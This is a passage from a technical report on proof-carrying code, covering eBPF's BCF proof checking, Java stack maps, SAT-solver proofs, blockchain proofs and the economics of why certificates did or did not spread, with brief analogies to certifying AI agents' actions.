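The kernel pauses its analysis and sends this condition to user space, where an automated solver called cvc5 proves that no such `s` exists and returns a proof of 715 steps and 17,244 bytes. The kernel's proof checker checks in order that each step follows one of its rules, and that the last step rules out the condition the kernel sent. The verifier then drops the impossible path and accepts the program.

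A person can prove the same thing in three or four lines, but the checker's rules allow only very small steps. One rule, for example, permits concluding `A` from `A ∧ B`. The program's nine instructions occupy 72 bytes, so the proof is about 240 times as large as the program, compared with about three times for the packet filters of 1996. The proof's size matters less than it would have in 1996, because the proof only travels between two programs on the same machine.

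As in PCC, the consumer (here the kernel) computes the statement to be proved, so the solver can't substitute an easier one. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code. The checker has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules. Sun argues that even at that size the checker is much easier to maintain than the verifier, because each rule is independent of the others, whereas a new feature in the verifier can interact with all the existing ones.

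Sun tested BCF on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and with BCF's help the verifier accepted 403 of them. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took about 3 seconds to check. That proof was about as large as BCF permits, since Sun's checker code limits proofs to 8 MiB (8,388,608 bytes).

These results concern safe programs that the verifier rejects. BCF does little about unsafe programs that the verifier accepts, because the kernel runs the proof checker only when the verifier would otherwise reject a program. If the verifier computes a wrong range, as in the 2018 bug, it accepts the program without requiring a proof. The trusted base also grows, since the kernel would contain the old verifier, the new checker and the code that generates the conditions to be proved. Exoverifier would have replaced the verifier, a more ambitious and much more disruptive change.

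### The maintainers' response

Alexei Starovoitov, one of the lead developers of eBPF, answered Sun's proposal eight days later. "This is not a review yet," he wrote (Starovoitov, 2025). He asked why the results covered only 512 of the about 1,500 program files in Sun's published collection. He also said that many of the failures looked alike, and asked which weaknesses the verifier had beyond the three examples in the research paper.

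The case for BCF depends largely on the second question. If a few patterns cause most rejections, maintainers can fix them one at a time, as they did for equal registers, and Linux does not need a proof checker. A general method like BCF makes more sense if new patterns keep appearing.

Sun replied that the collection held 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source program with different settings, and that removing duplicates left 512. Sun had tried to sort the failures by error message but found too many kinds. A second reply from Sun gave new examples, including one from a program that records system calls. The program makes sure that the lower half of `r8` is at most 499. Later it keeps only the last nine bits of `r8` and uses them as a position in a table of 501 bytes. The position is still at most 499, so the access is safe, but the verifier determines only that it is between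 0 and 511 and rejects the program. Sun argued that small improvements to the verifier would not easily solve such cases.

The same message also contains an error. In another example, `w1` holds a number from 0 to 255, `w2` holds `w1 − 4`, and the program continues only if `w2` is at least 2. Sun concluded that `w1` must be at least 6, so a later path where `w1` is 0 can never run. But the comparison treats `w2` as unsigned, and in 32-bit arithmetic 0 − 4 wraps around to 4,294,967,292, which passes the check. The instructions Sun quotes therefore allow that path. Sun had done this analysis by hand and invited corrections. The error does not affect the 403 accepted programs, but it is a good reason to have a machine check such reasoning.

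Sun conceded that many of the failures had similar causes because they were found by compiling the same programs in different ways. The result of 403 out of 512 is therefore a fair test of BCF on hard cases, but it does not show what share of rejections BCF would fix in practice.

Linux does not appear to have adopted BCF. In February 2026 the patch tracker Patchew still listed the November version, and no later record shows that the maintainers merged it. They were planning a different approach. *BPF in the agentic era* (Alden, 2026) reports on a talk in which Starovoitov proposed adding run-time checks to eBPF programs and steering programmers towards the language Rust. He rejected moving the verifier to user space, because the kernel would then have to trust the verifier's result. That objection does not directly apply to BCF or Exoverifier, which give the kernel a proof it can check.

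Run-time checks make the verifier's imprecision much less of a problem. In the program that records system calls, the kernel could insert a test before the write and stop the program if the position is above 500. Zingerman says the ranges could be used in future to remove such checks where they are unnecessary. If the verifier then missed a fact, the program would still load, but it would make one extra comparison each time it ran. CCured made the same trade-off for C programs in 2002.

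Huang (2026), in *Research Update*, makes a small comparison of the two approaches. Huang's team at the University of Michigan built ePass, which inserts run-time checks into a rejected program and resubmits it to the verifier. Of 23 real programs that the verifier had wrongly rejected, ePass fixed 21 and BCF fixed 19. The team chose the programs and built one of the tools, so the difference of two means little. The maintainers may care more that ePass adds only 112 lines to the kernel. ePass can also stop some attacks that exploit verifier bugs, because a check inserted before a memory access tests the real value. However, a program repaired by ePass may stop partway through, while BCF leaves the program unchanged.

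Jia and colleagues proposed that a trusted compiler check programs written in the safe part of Rust and sign them, and that the kernel check only the signature. Timers and similar mechanisms would stop programs that run too long. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this general kind, which needs no separate verification in the kernel. But the kernel then has to trust a large compiler, which PCC was designed to avoid. Starovoitov's plan keeps the verifier, but *Rust-BPF updates* (Starovoitov, 2026) says that supporting all of Rust still requires a "more fundamental rewrite" of it. At the Linux Plumbers Conference of October 2026, developers of processor schedulers also wanted to write their eBPF code in Rust. Righi's *The sched_ext Microconference* reports that prototypes exist but are not ready.

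Fink and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich had proposed a talk on PCC for the same conference. They wanted a certificate to supply all the invariants and a small checker in the kernel to confirm them using a fixed list of eBPF-specific rules. Their prototype covered only some eBPF programs, but early experiments suggested that checking could be faster than the verifier's search on large programs, where the verifier must explore many paths. In August the conference website still listed the talk as not scheduled, and no later record shows whether it took place.

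### A safety policy that keeps changing

Fink describes the safety policy as a central design problem, because the proof generator and the checker must share it. The policy must cover every instruction and every kernel function that a program may call, along with the resources those functions provide. All of these change as Linux develops. Starovoitov notes in *HOWTO* that parts of the kernel's interface are deliberately left undefined so that developers can change them.

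When Linux developers let eBPF programs take a lock, they extended the verifier to check that a program holds only one lock at a time and releases it before it ends. Necula and Lee sketched a very similar lock policy in 1996. Linux thus enforces a rule that goes beyond memory safety, but the rule exists as C code in the verifier, and the developers could add the feature and its check together.

In a proof-carrying design, the same change would require a new formal rule, a checker that applies it, and an update to every proof generator. A program's old certificate might not be valid on the new kernel, and a new certificate might not be valid on old kernels that are still widely used. Nelson and colleagues suggested freezing the kernel's side. That would work for the proof checker, since logic does not change, but the definition of safety would still have to change whenever programs were allowed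 to call a new function.

BCF largely avoids this problem. The verifier still defines the policy, and the solver proves each condition from the kernel on the same machine that will run the program, so no certificate has to stay valid after a kernel upgrade. But this works only because the consumer's machine has the time and software to find the proof, work that PCC was supposed to spare the consumer.

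### Unverified helpers and an agent's tools

Even a perfect proof about an eBPF program covers only the program's own instructions. Much of the useful work happens in helper functions, which are ordinary, unverified kernel code that the program calls to look up or change something. Jia and colleagues counted 249 helpers in Linux 5.18, released in 2022, and found that developers were adding about 50 every two years.

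Some helpers are simple, such as one that looks up the current process's ID and calls no other function, but `bpf_sys_bpf` can end up calling 4,845 kernel functions. About a third of all helpers can end up calling more than 500. In 2021 and 2022, developers fixed 18 security-related bugs in helpers and 22 in the verifier.

Jia and colleagues used helpers to break two of the verifier's guarantees, that programs access memory safely and that they finish. The verifier checks the arguments that a program passes to a helper, but it does not check deep inside them. When the researchers passed `bpf_sys_bpf` a data structure containing an invalid address, the helper followed the address and crashed the kernel. To break the second guarantee, they nested calls to `bpf_loop`, a helper that repeats a piece of code a given number of times. The resulting program passed the verifier and ran for 800 seconds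 while holding a lock that other parts of the kernel needed. They calculated that with more nesting it could run for millions of years.

An AI agent's tools have much the same role as helpers, since a proof about a tool call relies on a description of the tool. Both failures that Jia and colleagues demonstrated could occur with tools too. A tool's description might cover the amount of a payment but not an instruction in an attached file, or many calls that are harmless individually might add up to something nobody intended. A contract can guard against the second failure if its condition covers the running total, as the travel contract's spending limit does.

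The growth in the number of helpers is also a warning, because the same thing could happen with agents. Jia and colleagues explain that developers add helpers partly because the verifier rejects the code they would otherwise write, or because eBPF cannot express it. Similarly, if an agent cannot prove that its script for paying 300 invoices is safe, its owner may be tempted to supply a single tool that pays them all. The proof then becomes easy, because the difficult reasoning has moved into the tool, where no proof is required.

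Agents have some advantages over eBPF programs when they call outside code. An eBPF helper runs inside the kernel, so a bug in it can overwrite any part of the system, including the verifier. A hotel's booking service runs on the hotel's own computers, so it can charge the wrong amount but cannot alter the program that checks the agent's proofs, and that program can still refuse the next call. The agent's owner can also limit it to five tools, while the Linux kernel comes with hundreds of helpers. Finally, the owner can require a proof for each call with its actual amount and recipient, whereas the eBPF verifier has to approve all of a program's future calls before the program runs.

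Agents are worse off in another way, because their owners usually cannot read the software behind the tools they use, such as a bank's or an airline's. An owner may learn that a tool's description is wrong only after the agent has relied on it. Helpers are open code, so the people who maintain the verifier can read them, repair them and, with enough effort, prove them correct. When Jia and colleagues reported the crash in `bpf_sys_bpf`, the kernel's developers could trace the fault in their own source code.

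## Certificate schemes that did spread

Linux developers kept the search for safety arguments inside the kernel, but three kinds of certificate are in regular use elsewhere. Java virtual machines require type annotations called stack maps, the main competition for satisfiability solvers requires proofs, and some blockchain programs accept a short cryptographic proof instead of repeating a computation. Stack maps are the closest of the three to PCC, and Java's developers left a public record of what requiring them broke.

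### How Java verifies a program

A Java compiler translates source code into bytecode, the instructions for an imaginary computer called the Java virtual machine, and stores it in class files. Web browsers that ran Java programs downloaded these files. Oracle's *Chapter 4. The class File Format* explains that the browser could not determine whether a trustworthy compiler or an attacker had produced them.

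Most bytecode instructions take inputs of particular types from a stack and put their result back on it. The instruction `iadd`, for example, requires two integers on top of the stack. If a program could use an integer as an object reference, it could access memory it isn't allowed to. The virtual machine could prevent this by checking types before every instruction, but that would slow programs down a lot.

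Leroy's *Java bytecode verification* describes the usual solution. When the virtual machine loads a class, a verifier goes through the code using types in place of values. At `iadd` it confirms that the top two stack entries are integers and replaces them with one integer. Where two paths meet, it chooses the most specific type that covers the types from both. If a variable holds an object of class `D` on one path and of class `E` on the other, and both are subclasses of `C`, the verifier treats it as a `C` from then on. If it holds an integer on one path and an object on the other, the program may not read it after that point.

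Loops can make the verifier go back over code it has already examined. Loenko (2007), in *Java Class File Verification based on Constraint Propagation*, gives this example, in which `MyElement` is a subclass of `Element` and `next()` returns an `Element`:

`for (Element e = new MyElement(); e != null; e = e.next()) { ... }`

The table shows the type that the verifier assigns to `e`. The last column shows the same check with a stack map.

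| Point in the program | First pass | Second pass | Single pass with a stack map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the loop | `MyElement` | `Element` | `Element`, as recorded |
| Call to `next()` | `MyElement` | `Element` | `Element` |
| Jump back to the start | `Element`, which differs from the start | `Element`, no change | `Element`, which matches the record |

On the first pass the verifier treats `e` as a `MyElement`. At the end of the loop `e` may be any `Element`, so the verifier has to check the body again with the more general type. According to Leroy, the verifier usually examines each instruction no more than twice, but a hostile program can make it repeat the work far more often and keep the machine busy for a long time.

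Verification leaves some safety checks to be made while the program runs. The virtual machine still tests array positions and null references, and Java's libraries still decide whether a program may open a file. Leroy notes that most known attacks by Java applets, the small programs in web pages, exploited bugs in the libraries without breaking the type rules.

A signature cannot replace verification. Loenko describes a signed class `A` that stores an object of class `B` in a field meant for class `C`. This is safe on the developer's computer, where `B` is a subclass of `C`. But if the user's computer has a different, validly signed `B` that is not a subclass of `C`, `A` creates a vulnerability that attackers could exploit.

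### Stack maps for cards and phones

Java smart cards could not run the ordinary verifier because a typical card had one or two kilobytes of working memory and a processor about 1,000 times slower than a personal computer's. Some cards therefore refused to load new code, and others used cryptography to check that another computer had verified the code.

Eva and Kristoffer Rose proposed dividing the work differently, an idea that Leroy says PCC inspired. The producer works out the types at each point that the program can jump to and sends them with the code. The card then checks in a single pass that the code fits these types. Klein and Nipkow (2001), in *Verified lightweight bytecode verification*, call this an instance of PCC in which the type annotation serves as the proof. They also used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a version of the method sound and complete.

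In Loenko's example, the stack map records that `e` is an `Element` at the start of the loop. The checker confirms that the initial `MyElement` is a kind of `Element`, checks the loop body using the recorded type, and confirms that `e` is still an `Element` at the jump back. The record is a loop invariant, like those that code producers had to supply under PCC.

A false record does not help an attacker. If it gives the type as `MyElement`, the check fails at the jump back, because not every `Element` is a `MyElement`. If it gives the more general type `Object`, the check fails at the call to `next()`, which requires an `Element`.

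The idea reached phones before it reached personal computers. Bracha and Buckley's *Preface to the Java SE 7 Edition* traces it from Eva Rose's master's thesis about smart cards to Java ME, the edition of Java for small devices. In Java ME, a tool called a preverifier added the stack maps on the developer's workstation. Oracle's *CLDC Byte Code Typechecker* reports that the checker on the device took about ten kilobytes of code and used less than 100 bytes of working memory for typical class files. The stack maps made the files 5 to 15% larger.

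Leroy gives a much higher figure for certificates, about 50% of the size of the code they annotate. The two figures measure different things, since a class file contains names, constants and other data besides code. Later designs also omitted types that the checker could infer during its single pass.

There were alternatives to stack maps even on small devices. Leroy describes a smart-card verifier that gives each variable one type throughout a method, so it needs very little memory. A tool rewrites the program beforehand to fit this restriction, which makes typical code less than 2% larger. Loenko objected that adding stack maps to a signed file invalidates its signature, and proposed a verifier that needed no annotations and was still faster and smaller than the ordinary one.

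### From phones to all of Java

Personal computers had enough memory for the old verifier, so the main argument for using stack maps on them was speed. A feature request in the bug tracker of OpenJDK, the open-source Java project, proposed bringing the phone design into standard Java because it reduced verification time. But a single pass is only modestly faster if the old verifier seldom looks at an instruction more than twice.

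The standards process took four years, from the recruitment of the expert group in December 2002 to the final version in December 2006 (Java Community Process, *JSR 202*, 2006). Stack maps in the phone format made class files about 10% larger, and during this process the designers produced a compact version that reduced the increase to less than 5% (OpenJDK, 2005).

Sun, the company that owned Java, invited programmers to attack the new verifier before its release, in a campaign called "Crack the Verifier!" Computerwoche's *Sun to put Java security upgrade to the test* reports that the old verifier had been in use for ten years. The campaign did not find every bug, since a later OpenJDK report describes the new verifier accepting a class file with an incorrect stack map.

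Sun introduced the requirement in stages, using the version number that every class file contains:

| Class file version | Introduced with | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Earlier editions of Java | The old verifier works out the types, and the file needs no stack maps |
| 50 | Java SE 6, 2006 | The new verifier checks the stack maps, but the virtual machine may fall back on the old one if the check fails |
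| 51 and above | Java SE 7, 2011 | The new verifier must accept the file, and there is no fallback |

Oracle's specification calls the fallback a pragmatic adjustment to give the makers of programming tools time to adapt. Files that needed the fallback loaded more slowly because the virtual machine tried both verifiers, which gave tool makers a reason to fix their output.

Most programmers didn't have to do anything, because the compiler wrote the stack maps. Old files kept working too, but a standard virtual machine still needs the old verifier for files below version 50. The change therefore made its trusted base larger, whereas on phones the annotations made the trusted base smaller.

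### What the requirement broke

Many Java tools change bytecode after compilation, for example to count how often each line runs. If a tool adds a jump and doesn't update the stack maps, the certificate no longer matches the code.

In July 2010, while Java 7 was still in development, Keith McGuigan of Oracle removed the fallback to the old verifier for new class files. Rémi Forax, a Java developer, objected that this would break tools that rewrite programs as they run. Some of these tools were older than stack maps, and others threw the stack maps away because writing new ones took longer than running the old verifier. McGuigan (2010), in *bug 6693236 fix*, replied that the fallback had been a stopgap for years, and that a tool that could not produce stack maps should not modify the new files. He added that users who didn't care about verification could switch it off, but warned that this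 was "dangerous territory".

The failures came as Forax had predicted. In September 2011 Frédéric Camblor moved a project to Java 7, and most of its tests failed with the message "Expecting a stackmap frame at branch target". They passed again when he returned to Java 6. The cause was Cobertura, a tool that inserts code into a program to measure how much of it the tests cover. Camblor asked for an option to restore the old behaviour. McGuigan (2011) answered in *Expecting a stackmap frame at branch target* that new features in Java 7 depended on the new verifier.

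A bug report from JBoss, a maker of Java server software, describes a similar fault in Javassist, a widely used library for editing bytecode. Javassist read a Java 7 class, changed it in a way that was acceptable for Java 6, and saved it still labelled as Java 7. According to the report, the only workaround was to return to the old verifier.

None of these programs was malicious, and each might have run correctly. They failed the requirement because something between the producer and the consumer had changed the code without renewing its certificate. Java could overcome this because the tool makers had to follow Oracle's format to handle new programs.

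### Twenty years until nobody could opt out

Java users could still switch off all bytecode verification with the `-Xverify:none` option. In 2019 Oracle's developers marked it for removal. Seigel, in *Deprecate -Xverify:none option*, argued that the option leaves applications open to malicious code and makes errors harder to find. Shipilev (2019), in *RFR 8214719*, opposed the plan because developers used the option to avoid the overhead of verifying class files they already knew to be good.

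Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026) announced in May that Java 27 would remove the option, so programs started with it would fail with an error. That was 20 years after stack maps entered standard Java. A separate setting that limits verification to code from outside sources remains.

The standard still used the older, weaker rule in 2008, when Besson, Jensen and Turpin published *Computing stack maps with interfaces*. Under that rule, the verifier ignored interfaces, which are lists of methods that a class is declared to provide, and the virtual machine tested them at run time. The three researchers found a way to compute stack maps that made these tests unnecessary, with almost no change to the checker.

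### Proofs from satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula whose variables can be true or false and searches for values that make the formula true. Engineers use such solvers to look for faults in chips and software. If the solver finds suitable values, it answers "satisfiable" and prints them, so anybody can test them. An answer of "unsatisfiable" often means that a design has no fault of a certain kind, but it comes with no values to test, and the solver may have overlooked a solution.

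Here is a small formula with no solution, where `∨` means "or" and `¬` means "not":

`(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b)`

Each bracket is called a clause. Nathan Wetzler, Marijn Heule and Warren Hunt presented the standard proof format, DRAT, in 2014. A DRAT file writes `a` as 1 and `b` as 2, uses a minus sign for "not", and ends each line with 0. This file proves that the formula has no solution:

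| Line | Meaning | How the checker confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| `1 0` | Add the clause `a` | If `a` were false, the first clause would make `b` true, which contradicts the second |
| `d 1 2 0` | Delete `a ∨ b` | Deleting a clause cannot remove a solution |
| `0` | Add the empty clause, which nothing satisfies | Since `a` is true, the third clause makes `b` true, which contradicts the fourth |

If the fourth clause were missing, the formula would have a solution, with `a` and `b` both true. The checker would then find no contradiction at the last line and would reject the proof.

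DRAT also allows some steps that do not follow from the earlier clauses, as long as they cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable `x` as an abbreviation for `a ∧ b`. Modern solvers simplify formulas in such ways, and a format that allowed only strict deduction would need much longer proofs.

Producing the proof takes little extra programming. A modern solver already derives new clauses as it searches, and each one records why part of the search failed. To write a proof, the solver prints every clause it adds or deletes.

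The SAT Competition, where research groups compare their solvers, first offered separate tracks for certified answers, then made proofs compulsory in the main track in 2016. There was good reason to distrust solvers, because Robert Brummayer, Florian Lonsing and Armin Biere had tested them on random formulas in 2010 and found crashes, false solutions and wrong verdicts. Random tests reveal a bug only if they happen to trigger it, whereas checking a proof exposes a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer on the formula where it occurs. It also exposes solvers that reach the right answer but record their reasoning incorrectly.

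The proofs can be enormous. In 2016 Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that nobody can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue without giving the same colour to three numbers where `a² + b² = c²`. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Heule's proof of a related result the following year took up two petabytes, ten times as much.

Checking can also take longer than solving. In several years the competition allowed 5,000 seconds for solving a formula and 40,000 for checking the proof. Requiring proofs therefore saves the organisers no computing time, but it means they need to trust only a checker that is much simpler than the dozens of programs submitted by competing teams. The neural network verification competition does not yet require such proofs.

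### Short proofs on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep without a central authority. On Ethereum, one of the largest, these computers traditionally repeat every computation to confirm it, so computation on the chain is scarce and users pay for each step. This makes it worthwhile to do a long computation elsewhere and submit the result with a short proof.

Suppose the computation starts with a number and squares it `n` times. Write `w(0), w(1), …, w(n)` for the successive values. The prover finds a polynomial `w(x)` that passes through all of them. Every step is correct exactly if there is another polynomial `q(x)` for which

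`w(x + 1) − w(x)² = x(x − 1)…(x − n + 1) · q(x)`

The product on the right is zero at each of the points 0 to `n − 1`, so the left side must be zero there too, which means each value is the square of the one before. If any step is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials. Since their degree is at most `2n`, they agree at no more than `2n` points.

The verifier therefore doesn't need to look at all the steps. It tests the equation at one random point. If the arithmetic uses `p` different numbers, a false claim passes with probability at most

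`2n / p`

For a million steps and a typical `p` of about `2^254`, this chance is less than one in `2^230`. A cryptographic commitment forces the prover to fix both polynomials before anyone chooses the random point. Real systems add steps to confirm the first and last values and to keep the verifier's work small.

In 2010, Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer extended the idea to computations that pass from one party to the next, and called the result proof-carrying data. Each party checks the proof that arrives with the data, does its own step, and attaches a new proof. The new proof shows that the latest step was done correctly and that the previous proof was valid, so it stays short however long the history becomes.

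The main use on Ethereum is the rollup, a service that processes many transactions outside the chain and submits one proof for the whole batch. Under the prices that Ethereum adopted in 2019, the main part of checking a common type of proof costs

`45,000 + 4 × 34,000 = 181,000`

units of computation, while a simple payment costs 21,000. The proof pays for itself from the ninth payment on, if one ignores the cost of publishing the transaction data. In a batch of 1,000 payments it adds 181 units to each.

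Generating a proof takes far more work than running the computation. In 2025 several teams proved most Ethereum blocks within 12 seconds, the time between blocks, but they needed between 16 and about 200 graphics processors. One ordinary computer can execute such a block in less than a second. The extra work is worthwhile only because a single proof saves thousands of other computers from executing the block again.

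Such a proof shows that somebody ran a particular program correctly, but not that the program is safe. If a bug in a rollup's program lets anyone withdraw a stranger's money, a thief can obtain a valid proof for the withdrawal. PCC's proofs, by contrast, were about safety. A blockchain proof can enforce a safety policy only if the program itself checks that the policy is met, as in Gabbay's proposal for agent actions.

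The proof system can also be wrong. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon found a mistake in the published method behind Zcash, a digital currency that had relied on short proofs since 2016. The mistake would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins with proofs that every computer would have accepted. The developers fixed it that year and disclosed it in 2019. Like the false rule in Special J, it had gone unnoticed for years.

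### What the three have in common

Four conditions might explain why these certificates spread:

| Condition | Java | SAT Competition | Blockchains | General PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body fixes the property | Yes, in the Java specification | Yes, "this formula has no solution" | Partly: the form of the claim is fixed, but each service names its own program | No, each consumer was to write a policy |
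| Software produces the certificates | Yes, the compiler | Yes, the solver | Yes, at great expense | Only for type safety |
| The consumer cannot cheaply do the work alone | True of cards and phones, not of personal computers | Not in computing time | Yes | True at first, but run-time checks were a cheap substitute |
| A gatekeeper can refuse | Yes, the virtual machine | Yes, the organisers | Yes, the program on the chain | In principle, but no major platform did |

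In all three cases, software produced the certificates automatically and a gatekeeper required them. These two conditions also depend on each other. Oracle could refuse files without stack maps because its own compiler had been writing stack maps for years, so the refusal affected a few tools and hardly any programmers. In 2000, an operating system that refused programs without PCC proofs would have had almost no programs to run.

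The third condition fails as it stands. Personal computers could verify Java without help, and the SAT Competition may spend more time on checking than the solvers spend on solving. The organisers do lack a quick way to get an answer they can trust, and the condition fits them better in that form. It still doesn't fit standard Java, where the old verifier had done the job for ten years. Sun developed stack maps for phones because memory was scarce, but they probably spread to other computers more because Sun controlled both the compiler and the virtual machine.

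All three cases are successes, so they cannot show that the conditions are sufficient. Linux is a useful comparison because its kernel has one policy for eBPF programs and can refuse any of them, yet it doesn't require proofs. The kernel can do most of the safety analysis itself, and no standard compiler supplies the certificates. This fits the pattern, although one case where certificates did not spread, among only a handful of cases, is weak evidence.

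The clearest thing general PCC lacked was a common property to prove, so platforms had nothing definite to require. Java and the SAT Competition solved this problem by not letting consumers write their own policies. Blockchains kept some of that freedom, because anyone can write the program whose execution the proof certifies, but users must then judge for themselves whether the program is safe.

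AI agents would have a gatekeeper. An agent that pays through a bank or acts through a company's accounts needs permission for each action, and the bank or company can refuse requests that lack a certificate. Certificates would also be produced automatically for routine actions under a well-written contract, though less reliably for actions that involve new code.

AI agents do not yet have a common property to certify. Banks could agree on one for payments, perhaps starting from the reviewed templates that Ciliberto and colleagues suggest, but nobody has proposed a single rule that would suit payments, emails and software changes alike. The third condition also holds for only some actions, since a bank can check a simple spending limit without a proof.

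The trouble with Cobertura and Javassist could recur here. Software between an agent and a bank may convert the currency, add a fee or reformat the request. If an agent proves that a payment of 900 EUR is safe and a booking service then adds a fee of 15 EUR, the proof does not cover the 915 EUR that reaches the bank. The bank should reject the request even if 915 EUR is within the customer's budget, and the agent has to learn about the fee and prove that the new payment is safe.

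## Who pays for the proof and who benefits

In proof-carrying code (PCC), the producer has to create the proof, while the consumer gets the safety. A software company that attached proofs to its programs in 2000 would have earned nothing extra, because no major operating system checked them. Adding a proof checker to an operating system would have achieved little, because almost no programs came with proofs. Each side could sensibly wait for the other, even if both would have gained had everyone switched at once.

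### An illustration with two thresholds

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can keep a useful method out of a market. Suppose 100 producers each offer one program to the same 100 consumers. A producer that certifies its program spends 60,000 EUR a year on proofs. Consumers that check proofs buy more outside software, and each of them is worth an extra 1,500 EUR a year to every producer that certifies. A consumer that checks proofs spends 20,000 EUR a year on its safety policy and proof checker, and saves 800 EUR on each certified program. If `x` producers certify and `y` consumers check, then certifying pays if

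`1,500 × y > 60,000`, which requires more than 40 consumers that check,

and checking pays if

`800 × x > 20,000`, which requires more than 25 producers that certify.

| Producers that certify | Consumers that check | Yearly result for each such producer | Yearly result for each such consumer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | −15,000 EUR | −4,000 EUR | Both sides give up |
| 30 | 50 | +15,000 EUR | +4,000 EUR | Others join |
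| 100 | 100 | +90,000 EUR | +60,000 EUR | Everyone stays |

If nobody is taking part yet, the first producer to certify would lose 60,000 EUR and the first consumer to check would lose 20,000 EUR. So nobody starts, although full adoption would be worth 15 million EUR a year to the 200 firms combined.

A certifying compiler might break the deadlock by cutting the producer's cost to 3,000 EUR, since three consumers would then be enough to make certifying worthwhile. A company that controls every consumer's software, as Oracle did with standard Java, can also break it by raising `y` from 0 to 100 with a single decision.

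A cheap alternative to proofs creates a different problem, because it reduces what consumers gain from checking them. Suppose run-time checks already prevent most of the harm, so that a consumer saves only 150 EUR on each certified program. Even 100 certified programs would then save it 15,000 EUR, less than the policy and checker cost, so it would not start checking however cheap the proofs became. Fault isolation was such an alternative to PCC, since it protected memory and slowed programs only modestly. For consumers who cared only about memory, the small gain from PCC may have mattered more than the waiting.

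Producers can also benefit from certificates that no consumer ever sees. In Denney and Jensen's *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Proof-Carrying Code and Software Certification* (2009), Juan Chen of Microsoft Research describes Bartok, a Microsoft certifying compiler that about 30 developers used every day. The types that served as its safety proof took up about 36% as much space as the code and data, and checking them took about 2% of the compilation time. The linker, the tool that assembles the finished program, then discarded the types. A complete proof was impossible anyway, because the programs used libraries from other compilers.

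### Cedilla Systems and the patent

Peter Lee and George Necula, the inventors of PCC, tried to sell it through their company Cedilla Systems, which ran from November 1998 to December 2000. The company was building a checker for code consumers, designed to work on anything from a desktop computer to a smart card, and a Java compiler called Special J for code producers.

The design made it less risky for a developer to certify programs before customers began checking proofs. Colby and colleagues explain that existing tools could load a certified program like any other and would ignore the proof. A developer could therefore send the same file to every customer, whether or not the customer checked proofs. But this compatibility gave developers no reason to certify programs while nobody checked the proofs.

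Cedilla's main selling point was speed. Its demonstration compared three versions of a small graphics program: safe but slow Java bytecode, fast but unsafe machine code from a C compiler, and Cedilla's own certified machine code, which was meant to be both fast and safe. In 2000 both tools were still prototypes, and the company planned to release them for public use.

Colby and colleagues mention "current applications" on small embedded systems but name no customers. There appears to be no public account of who, if anyone, bought the technology, or of why Cedilla closed. Its compiler was unfinished, other companies were making ordinary Java faster, and investors were abandoning technology start-ups in late 2000. Any one of these could have been enough to close the company, so its closure is weak evidence about whether a finished product would have sold.

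The inventors also applied for a US patent in 1997. Google Patents lists Necula and Lee's *Safe to execute verification of software* as "Expired - Fee Related", which means the owner stopped paying the renewal fees. Google warns that its status labels are not legal conclusions. An owner with valuable licences would normally keep paying, so the patent probably earned little. There seems to be no record of a licence or lawsuit. It is harder to tell whether the patent put anyone off, since a company that avoided PCC for fear of a lawsuit would have had no reason to announce it. The patent did not stop academic research, which continued for years in the United States and Europe.

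### MOBIUS and the market for phone software

The largest public attempt to get PCC into use was probably MOBIUS, a project the European Commission helped fund from 2005 to 2009. It aimed for the "practical uptake" of PCC on networks of phones and other devices, with a focus on Java.

The MOBIUS report on scenarios argues that PCC's usual picture of one producer and one consumer does not fit this market. A service provider might buy a general program from a software company and adapt it to its needs. A server might then personalize the program for each user, and the software company might later release an update. Each change can invalidate the certificate, and someone then has to pay for a new one. The software company can't prove anything about changes it hasn't seen, and the service provider may not have the skills to write a proof. MOBIUS researchers studied how to combine proofs about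 separate parts and how to recheck only what an update had changed. Both methods would lower the cost of a new certificate, but they don't determine who should pay for it.

The report also considers having a trusted intermediary check the proof when checking is too much work for the device. This is sensible engineering but weakens the commercial case for PCC. A phone that trusts an intermediary needs only the intermediary's signature, so the intermediary can replace the proof with testing or human review without changing anything on the phone.

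The MOBIUS project's website advertised that PCC checks what a program does instead of where it came from, and so needs no global system for deciding whom to trust. Phone manufacturers and network operators already had such a system, using signatures to decide which Java programs could use sensitive functions. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, more than a year before MOBIUS ended. A store can also handle payments and withdraw bad apps, which a proof checker cannot do.

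Code signing and app stores plausibly took away the market MOBIUS was aiming for, although no operator is known to have said it rejected proof-carrying code for this reason. App stores cannot be the whole explanation, because operators already relied on signatures before MOBIUS began.

The MOBIUS project described stack maps on Java phones as the most successful and widely deployed use of PCC, but phones were already using them before the project started. In August 2009, the project's last month, the programme for the workshop Denney and Jensen chaired still included a talk on compressing proofs for the MOBIUS architecture, which no major phone platform adopted.

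### Why engineers avoid formal methods

Both attempts needed software companies that were willing to use formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol asked 170 leading specialists about the state of the field, and 130 replied. One question listed possible reasons why industry does not use formal methods more, and each expert could choose up to 12. Some of the results were:

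| Obstacle | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods do not fit into industrial design processes | 66.9% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| The methods do not fit into standard certification processes | 46.9% |
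| The methods cost too much, with no immediate benefit in sight | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

Few of the experts blamed cost, but their answers suggest that slow returns are a problem. Only 15.4% thought that formal methods pay for themselves immediately, while 58.5% expected a profit in the medium and long term. One expert commented that the benefits are hard to quantify while "companies get away with the consequences of their bad development". As with PCC, a company that skips verification saves money while its customers suffer from the bugs.

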